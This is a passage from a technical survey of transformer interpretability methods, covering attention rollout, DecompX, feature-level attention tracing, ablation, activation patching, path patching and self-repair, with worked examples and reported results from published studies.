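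Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer encoder that reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. To measure a token's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They also measured importance with gradients, and repeated the gradient comparison on a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to recognise sentiment. The table gives the average rank correlations with these measures.

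| Importance measure | Raw attention, first layer | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout, last layer | Flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, verb model | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, verb model | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, DistilBERT | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow are much better than the last layer's map in the verb model, where attention in the upper layers was almost uniform. They are barely better than the first layer's map, which does not require combining attention across layers. On DistilBERT, all the correlations are so low that the ranking of the methods hardly matters.

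Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods favour early tokens in a decoder. In a three-token decoder where every head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can see, rollout from the third position gives the first token 32% and the second 24% after two layers. After 12 layers, the first token gets 94%. This happens because the first position can attend only to itself, so any weight rollout assigns to it stays there through the remaining layers. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

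Researchers still use rollout, but sometimes make narrower claims about what it shows. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only to describe what the rollout matrix encodes, not how the model's hidden vectors change.

### What happens between the maps

Rollout roughly approximates the residual stream by giving it a fixed weight of one half. In a real model, a head's output can be large or small relative to the residual vector it is added to, and the ratio varies by layer and position. Information can also reach the output through the residual stream without any head moving it.

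Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained four-layer transformers to copy strings of brackets, a task that requires no information from other positions. One model reached over 96% accuracy, and several of its maps had neat patterns, such as one layer's attention to closing brackets, but these patterns had nothing to do with copying. The residual stream can carry each bracket straight to the output, so explaining the model's success by its neatest map would be wrong.

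MLPs cause a different problem, because they can create information that no single token had. In the three-token example, an MLP at position 2 could compare 7 with the copied 4 and write 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. A later head that reads this result depends on tokens 1 and 2 together, and there is no obvious way to say how much each contributed. MLPs can also supply facts that are not in the text. The maps would look the same in all these cases if the later queries and keys did not use what the MLP wrote.

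A map does not show what produced the queries and keys. Two heads can attend from "it" to "animal" with the same weight, one because "animal" is a noun and the other because an earlier layer marked "animal" as the thing that was tired.

### Adding gradients and value vectors

Later methods add some of the missing parts. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that rollout gives the same answer whichever output one wants to explain, and that it cannot separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. Their method extends the layer-wise relevance propagation that Voita and colleagues used to rank heads, carrying it from the score of one class back through all the layers, including the MLPs. At each attention map, it multiplies the relevance $R_l^h$ of every weight by the gradient of the class score, keeps only the positive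 products and averages over the heads:

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A_l^h \odot R_l^h\right)^{+}$$

It then multiplies the layers together, as rollout does. Chefer and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer. They masked from 10% to 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, in order of relevance, and averaged the model's accuracy over that range. They also compared the relevance maps with outlines of the objects. All figures are percentages.

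| Test | Raw attention | Rollout | Chefer's method | Chefer's method, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most relevant pixels masked first (lower is better) | 24.0 | 20.1 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| Accuracy, least relevant pixels masked first (higher is better) | 45.6 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 52.4 |
| Overlap with the object's outline (higher is better) | 46.4 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 59.9 |

The method improves modestly on rollout in the masking tests. The overlap improves more, but this is weaker evidence about the model, since a model may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. Most of the benefit seems to come from the gradients and relevance scores, because the method does nearly as well without combining any layers (last column).

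In the three-token example, the method would still assign token 2 some relevance. Position 2 is relevant to the output, and the identity matrix passes part of that relevance down to the token at the same position, regardless of which numbers at that position the head read.

Other methods keep rollout but replace the attention weights with better estimates of what each layer mixes. *GlobEnc* (2022) measures each token's contribution by its norm and includes the residual stream and both layer normalisations of each BERT layer. The two normalisations turned out to counteract each other, so including only one would distort the result. ALTI (2022) replaces the norm with a measure of how close each contribution is to the attention block's whole output.

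Both methods reduce each contribution to a single number before moving to the next layer. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, consider this the most serious weakness, because the next layer may read only part of the vector. DecompX instead splits the vector at every position into one part for each input token $k$, and carries the parts separately through the model:

$$x_i^{l} = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^{l}, \qquad o_{i \leftarrow k}^{h} = \sum_j a_{ij}^{h}\, x_{j \leftarrow k}^{l}\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

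After the first layer of the three-token example, the vector at position 2 is (7, 4, 0), the sum of (0, 4, 0) from token 1 and (7, 0, 0) from token 2. The second head reads only the second number, so it receives 4 from token 1 and nothing from token 2.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer map | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Flow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
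| DecompX, share of the output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The MLPs are harder to decompose, because applying a non-linear function to a sum does not generally give the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the function's actual input and output, so that the parts still add up to the right total. This can hide interactions between tokens. Suppose the function sets negative numbers to zero, and token 1 contributes 3 while token 2 contributes −4. The sum is −1 and the output is 0, so the line is flat and both tokens are assigned zero, even though the output would have been 3 without token 2.

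Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX gave more faithful explanations than gradients, GlobEnc and ALTI on several datasets. DecompX also shows whether a token counts for or against a class, which norms cannot do.

Researchers can use the same ideas to rank heads instead of tokens. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to manipulate a language model. They multiplied each head's direct effect on the decision by its ALTI contribution, then removed the six highest-ranked heads. When they ranked heads using correctly detected attacks, the classifier lost 257 detections, compared with 161 when they ranked by direct effect alone and 117 by contribution alone. The combined score did less well on harmless prompts. When they used those prompts to choose the six heads, removing them lost only 9 correct classifications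 out of about 20,000 harmless prompts, but 138 detected attacks, so those heads seem to matter more for detecting attacks.

Claims that one method is more faithful also depend on the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how much of the model's prediction survives. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the words identically, but the test keeps an average of 2.4 words for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the first looks better. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same average number of words. With this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words that are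 enough to preserve the predictions of Llama and Mistral models.

The test also separates two ways a word can matter. One version recalculates the model's attention weights after removing words, and the other keeps the original weights. Only the first version can detect a word that mainly affects where the heads attend.

### Why a head attends where it does

Rollout and DecompX treat the attention weights as fixed. So did the attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced earlier in 2025, which show how features in a model influence each other and the output. This keeps the arithmetic linear, but it can leave out the most important step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed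 that the model predicted "Sally" because information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Their method splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, as HeadVis later did. If $f_m$ are the features that make up the vector at the collecting position $i$, and $g_n$ those at position $j$, then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m \sum_n (f_m W_Q) \cdot (g_n W_K)$$

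plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to a link between two features. This is difficult when the features are many layers apart, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 23 trillion routes from bottom to top, including routes that skip layers and ignoring the choice of positions. They avoid this problem by extracting features at every layer, so that each link passes through only one layer of heads.

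In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it carried a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had added this feature to "Sally" after attending from it to "Aunt". When the researchers suppressed the feature in the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, Haiku predicted other typical aunt names instead of "Sally". They needed fewer than half as many heads if they froze the attention of the rest, which suggests that the other heads compensate when their attention can change.

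Another example shows that attention can carry information that is not in the attended vector. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the decisive information seemed to come from features at "banana", but differences in these features did not explain the answers. Instead, different heads moved the information. One set attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they do not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". A method that traces information back with fixed attention weights would end at "banana" both times and miss the comparison between the colour and the fruit.

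These breakdowns explain attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head might attend to a word mainly because something lowered the other words' scores, and Kamath and colleagues could find such cases only by manual inspection. In the "Aunt Sally" example, they also left out the effect of word order, which would matter if the text named several aunts.

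Luger and colleagues continued this work in 2026 with HeadVis. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head that picks out a foreign city in a list also attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" of "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the attention score pairs an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambia feature in the key. The word "a" has no connection with Zambia, but an earlier head had attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written Zambia features at its position.

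Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, reduced it to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. These results fit a head that responds to a mismatch between places, but a reader could not infer this from a line between "Ivory" and "a".

Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head that Kamath and colleagues had studied in multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer. In a large dataset, none of the passages where this head's attention was strongest were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend more generally to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this may be a single function but are not sure, because they have no description precise enough to test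 on every example.

### Models that solve a task without a readable map

Tracing features might recover an explanation that the maps hide, but a model's attention may follow no recognisable pattern in the first place. Wen and colleagues studied this possibility with Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The bounded version limits how deeply the brackets can nest.

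To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to know the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. The obvious solution is a head that attends to exactly that bracket, and earlier researchers had found such patterns in trained models. Wen and colleagues proved that a model does not need them. They consider a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. For the model to predict perfectly at every length, the second layer's scores must satisfy a balance condition. For any matching pair with opening bracket $o$ and closing bracket $c$, and any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ that collect information,

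$$s_{qo} - s_{qc} = s_{q'o} - s_{q'c}$$

The difference between the attention scores for the two brackets in a pair must therefore be the same whichever closing bracket attends to them. This lets their weighted value vectors cancel. For example, if the opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner, the partner's value vector can be twice as long and point in the opposite direction, so that the two weighted vectors sum to zero.

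The proof that balance is necessary works by adding matched pairs of brackets to a string, which should not affect the next closing bracket. If each pair added even a small amount to the total, a long enough series would outweigh everything else once layer normalisation rescaled that total. The model would then give nearly the same prediction for strings that need different closing brackets.

Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including uniform attention. In "[()", suppose each opening bracket adds a vector for its type and depth, and each closing bracket subtracts its partner's vector. The two round brackets cancel, leaving only the square bracket's vector. After layer normalisation restores that vector's length, an MLP can use it to determine that the next closing bracket must be "]". The attention map is an even grey because the matching happens entirely in the value vectors.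 Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and the models reached over 99% accuracy.

Two further theorems extend the argument. The first is that a model that is only nearly perfect on strings of length $N$ must still keep the trace of each matched pair small, within a limit that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The second is that setting some entries in the weight matrices of a large random transformer to zero can, with high probability, make it approximate any given smaller transformer. Two models that do different things can therefore have the same weight matrix, so inspecting that matrix alone would not tell them apart.

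Wen and colleagues tested what ordinary training produces by training two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting closing brackets, but most did not learn the expected pattern. The researchers then compared maps from models that differed only in their random starting parameters, adding up the squared differences between the weights in the maps. On one string of 16 brackets, the average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for random maps.

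Balance was a better guide to performance than a readable attention pattern. Models that came closer to meeting the balance condition did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and adding a training objective that encouraged balance improved accuracy at these lengths.

The theorems show that solutions with unreadable maps exist, but they do not show that training will find them. When Wen and colleagues fixed the simple first layer that their first theorem assumes, the average difference between maps fell from over 2 to 0.24, even though the theorem allows a wide range of patterns. This suggests that training can favour a narrow set of solutions, although different learning rates and ways of representing the brackets produced different maps. The necessity proof also requires perfect prediction at every length and value vectors that remain nonzero after centring, and real models may not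 meet these conditions.

Wen and colleagues argue that the conclusion also applies to larger models, because extra layers can pass their input on unchanged and extra freedom can only add solutions. This is correct about what such models can represent, but it is little evidence of how often training on ordinary text leads to unreadable maps, and heads with clear patterns do appear in BERT and translation models. They also define "interpretable" narrowly, as attending to the last unmatched bracket. A researcher who also examined the uniform model's value vectors could still work out that the model matches brackets by cancelling them.

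## Interventions that locate the responsible layers, heads and positions

A uniformly grey attention map, like those of the bracket models that Wen and colleagues trained with fixed attention, doesn't distinguish one position from another. Researchers can still change parts of such a model and measure the effect on its output. They mostly use four procedures to do this.

| Procedure | What researchers change | Question it answers |
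|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's output, to zero or an average | Does the model need this component, given everything else it has? |
| Activation patching | An activation, to its value on another input | Does this layer, head or position carry the difference between the two inputs? |
| Path patching | What one component passes to another | Does a head have its effect through this particular route? |
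| Attention knockout | Chosen entries in the attention maps | Does information have to pass directly between these positions in these layers? |

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms for these measurements come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method. Suppose a drug causes headaches, so some patients take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug then has an indirect effect through the aspirin (the mediator) and a direct effect that bypasses it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats a model's heads and neurons as mediators between its input and its output.

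One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the odds of "he" against "she" are about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the odds rise to about 13.1. If $y$ is the odds, the total effect of the change is

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

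Let $z$ be the mediator, for example the value of one neuron. To measure the direct effect, researchers change the word but hold the mediator at its value from the "nurse" run. To measure the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" but give the mediator its value from the "man" run:

$$\text{NDE} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,z_{\text{nurse}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{NIE} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

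If using the neuron's value from the "man" run raised the odds from 0.14 to 0.28, its natural indirect effect (NIE) would be 1, about a hundredth of the total effect. In a non-linear model, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, but Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did. They also used attention weights as mediators, which tests the effect of where a head attends separately from the effect of what it reads there.

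In work on transformers, a head's "direct effect" on a logit often means what the head adds to the logit without going through later heads. Mediation analysis uses the term for the part of an effect that does *not* pass through the head.

A component's direct contribution can be a poor guide to the effect of changing it by patching. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared direct contributions with patching effects in two reward models, which score answers during the training of chat models, using about 695 pairs of answers for each model. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. Nadaf thinks this may be because other pathways compensate for the change.

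### Ablation

Ablation takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs and record the output of interest, such as a logit difference.
2. Run it again with the component's output replaced, and let all later layers recompute.
3. Subtract one result from the other and average over the inputs.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested individual heads by giving each one a switch $\xi_h$, so that the attention block adds $\sum_h \xi_h o^h$ to the residual stream. Setting $\xi_h$ to 0 removes head $h$. They removed the 96 encoder heads of a large English–French translation model one at a time and compared each result with the full model's BLEU score of 36.05. Only 8 removals changed the score significantly, and in 4 of those cases the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points.

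Removing encoder heads one at a time can understate how much the model needs them. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, even when removing both could severely harm performance. Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those that a gradient-based score ranked as least important. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model before its translations became noticeably worse, and about 40% from a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply in both models.

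Voita and colleagues removed a much larger share of their encoder's heads than Michel and colleagues did, with little loss of performance, but they kept training the model while removing heads. Michel and colleagues did not retrain theirs, so their results are better evidence of how the original model works.

Most layers needed only their best head, but some needed more than one. Keeping only the best head had the largest effect in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source sentence, where it lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. In the layer before it, the drop was 1.55 points.

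The replacement value matters as well. Setting a head's output to zero is simple, but later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with an average. Suppose a head always adds between 1.8 and 2.2 to a logit difference, with an average of 2.0. If no other component compensates, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by about 2.0, while mean ablation changes it by at most 0.2. Both results are correct, because the head makes an important contribution to the logit difference but hardly distinguishes one input from another.

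With mean ablation, researchers must also choose which inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name occurs twice, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An average over such sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which helps the model complete the sentence, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information at each position.

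### Activation patching over layers and positions

To locate a fact, researchers can patch every combination of layer and position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, call their version causal tracing:

1. In the clean run, give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save the vector at every layer and position.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", so that the model is less likely to answer "Seattle".
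3. In the restored run, repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean vector at one layer and one position. Let everything after it recompute.
4. Record how much the probability of "Seattle" rises, and repeat for every cell of the grid.

The total effect is the difference between the clean and corrupted probabilities. The indirect effect of a cell is how much the probability rises above the corrupted run when that cell is restored. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the grid for a ten-token prompt takes 480 restored runs, one per cell.

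Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

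Restoring only the MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs there recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLPs by restoring a vector at the subject while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of its effect. The early vectors therefore seem to help only because MLPs in the middle layers process them. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern.

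Meng and colleagues hypothesise that the middle MLPs retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and that attention in later layers only copies those facts to where the model uses them. An attention map might show the end of the prompt attending to "Needle" in a later layer, but it could not show the retrieval, because an MLP works within one position.

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on them. The two methods can give opposite results for the same head. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one has no effect because the other still works. If both heads are necessary, noising either one breaks the answer,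 but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

The two inputs must also have the same number of tokens, or their positions will not correspond. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes deleted and inserted words from its patching experiments and uses only replacements and spelling errors that preserve the token count. It patches either all the positions where the tokens differ or all the positions where they match. If patching the matching positions has an effect, information about the error has already spread to them.

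### Blocking attention between positions

Causal tracing suggests where a model looks up a fact, but not when the fact reaches the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) tests this with attention knockout. Researchers choose the positions that attend, the positions to hide from them and a range of layers, then rerun the model and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. To hide position $c$ from position $r$, they set the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity before the softmax. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) gives this as a formula, here for layer $\ell$:

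$$M_{rc}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

A decoder uses the same operation to hide later tokens. Because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the other positions, some of the damage may come from the extra attention they receive, especially if the blocked position is an attention sink.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations* blocked attention from the last position to the subject, to the other words that express the relation, or to itself, across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Critical information reached the last position first from the relation and then, in later layers, from the subject. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test with prompts in English and other languages. In both cases, blocking attention to the subject and relation did the most damage in layers 10 to 20.

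Blocking a single layer is often not enough, because the information can pass through the next one. If a token between the subject and the end of the prompt has already copied the subject's information, the last position can also get it from there. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) therefore blocks several layers together. A small effect from blocking one layer is weak evidence that the model does not need the information.

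Control knockouts show whether blocking any attention in those layers would do the same damage. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies how a model chooses between options that each have a marker, a name and a description. It blocks ten sets of connections, in windows of four layers. Blocking one set tests whether a marker reads its own option's name, another whether it reads the description, and another whether markers compare options directly. If all ten did similar damage, a large drop would be weak evidence for the particular connection the researchers had in mind.

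### Path patching and a circuit for names

Patching a head's output changes everything after it, so the result does not show which later components used that output. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test a single route from a sending head to a receiver, such as the query of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with different names, and save the output of every head in both runs.
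2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sending head its output from the other prompt, and freeze all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Save the query, key or value that the receiving head would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, change only the receiver to the saved value, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with the original one.

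Freezing the other attention heads blocks any effect that would pass through them, but effects can still pass through the MLPs because these are recomputed. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends this technique into a general way to state and test claims about which paths matter.

Wang and colleagues used the method to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On sentences of this type, the model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. They traced the effects backwards from the logits.

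Three heads near the end of the model, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), raise the logit difference most. These *name movers* give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59 from the last position. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

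Two *negative name movers*, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the correct name but lower its logit. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues later studied.

Four earlier heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". Wang and colleagues call these *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject, John. When they patched the routes from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

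The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", but the most important information they pass on is the position of the first. They get it from earlier heads that have linked the two occurrences. Some of these, called *duplicate-token heads*, attend from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John" and depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers. A reader who sees an S-inhibition head attend to the second "John" would probably not guess that it passes on the position of the first.

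To separate the name from the position, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on altered sentences. The table shows the resulting logit difference.

| Name in the signal | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting only the position gave "John" the higher logit, even though the signal still carried the right name. Inverting only the name halved the logit difference but did not reverse it.

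The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. This is strong evidence that the circuit can do most of the task, but they left the MLPs in place. Removing all MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the results. If the circuit included every head that mattered, the results should have stayed similar. They stayed similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets where they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out heads that can matter once others are removed.

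Knowing the mechanism helped Wang and colleagues predict a weakness. They added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, John, the rate was 0.4%, so extra text alone does not explain the errors.

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of localisation to choose which heads in Qwen3-1.7B should keep ordinary attention. It kept ordinary attention in the heads that matter most for retrieval and gave the rest a form that needs less computation. With seven of these modified heads for every ordinary one, the model did as well on long texts as a model that had attention replaced in three of every four whole layers. Training after the change also contributed, so the result supports the choice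 of heads but doesn't show that the original model used only those heads.

### When other heads compensate

Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads took over, although Wang and colleagues had expected the task to fail. They selected eight of these heads and called them *backup name movers*. Before the removal, some already behaved like weak name movers, while others attended to both names or mainly to "John". Even the negative head 10.7 began to contribute to the correct answer after the removal.

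Path patching missed the backup heads because it puts activations from the altered prompt into the normal run. This method, called noising, can't detect a head that the model needs only when another one fails. An ablation therefore measures how the model works without a head, which can differ considerably from what the head does in a normal run.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout randomly disables parts of a model during training, so the model could learn to compensate for missing heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. The study also found late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token. If these layers lower the logit less when it is already reduced, they would hide part of the effect of removing an attention layer.

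*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for every head in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of its training data. Each head's output was replaced with its output on another input. If nothing compensates, the logit should fall by about the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} \approx \Delta\text{logit} + \text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head directly adds 2.0 to a logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.5, later components have restored about 1.5. This self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was imperfect, so replacing them usually still had a small effect. Rankings by ablation may therefore underrate these heads.

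### Choosing the corrupted input

Noise and word replacement remove different information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares them on several tasks, including the one with the names. Adding noise to the second "John" lowered the average probability of the correct name from 48.1% to 12.9%. The noisy vector doesn't represent any particular name, so the model can't easily detect that a name is repeated.

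If the second "John" is changed to "Mary" instead, the sentence still repeats a name, but the correct answer is now "John". Patching between these two sentences locates heads that carry information about which name is repeated. It would probably miss a head that only indicates whether a name is repeated, because that head's output would be similar in both sentences. Patching with a prompt that contains three different names would reveal that head.

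Replacing a word also keeps the input natural. The model was not trained on tokens with heavy noise added, so some components may respond to them in ways they never do on real text. Replacement also provides a natural second token for the logit difference. However, someone has to choose a suitable word for every prompt, ideally one with the same number of tokens as the original.

### When the code changes the wrong thing

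Even a simple ablation can be coded incorrectly. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an error in an existing program meant to set one head of GPT-2 small to zero. The program's hook, which is code that changes values while a model runs, was placed after the output projection instead of before it.

Suppose two heads output one number each, 3 and 1, and the output projection turns them into their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Setting the first head's output to zero before the projection gives 1 and −1. Setting the sum to zero after the projection gives 0 and 2, which removes contributions from both heads and leaves part of the first head's contribution in place.

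Huang compared the two methods on a copying task that used four common words in prompts like "A B C D. A B C", which the model should continue with "D". The effects of the 144 heads under the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. The misplaced hook still changed the model's output, so a user who only checked whether the ablation had an effect would have missed the error.

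The correct method selected heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Huang tested them on 100 examples not used in the selection. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws in either comparison had as large an effect.

Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and none is among the induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified in layers 5 and 6. Removing an early head can disturb many later computations, so these heads may affect copying without being specialised for it. To test this, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on simple addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger preplanned run with 500 examples, it fell to 0.056 (p =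 0.274). The heads matter for copying, but the evidence does not show that they matter for copying in particular. The same five-head procedure did find task-specific effects in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, so the result may depend on the model.

Accuracy would have been a poor measure in this experiment because GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the additions. Removing a head can't lower an accuracy of zero, and it can make the model much less confident about copying without changing the word it chooses. Log-probabilities show the effect in both cases. Huang used zero ablation throughout and did not check whether mean ablation would identify the same heads.

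### Finding a fact and changing it

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change it. Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, ROME, partly to test this. ROME changes one MLP matrix so that the vector for a subject such as the Space Needle leads to a new fact, for example that it is in Paris. The method worked well in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified on average.

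Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit to change an individual fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to change there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success at that layer was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

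These percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, with average scores above 96%. Most of the variation in success therefore probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets, which is stronger evidence.

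Tracing also differs from editing in that it tests which activations can restore the right answer after noise has obscured the subject, while editing tests where new weights can override that answer. Hase and colleagues tried an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing results then predicted editing success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Causal tracing may therefore correctly identify where information is active during a run but still be of little use for deciding which weights to edit.

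### Testing all heads together

Testing heads one at a time misses combinations, and GPT-2 small has about 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, too many to test separately. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead learn a gate between 0 and 1 for every head, keeping the model's weights fixed. Each gate scales its head's output before the output projection, where Huang recommends doing ablations.

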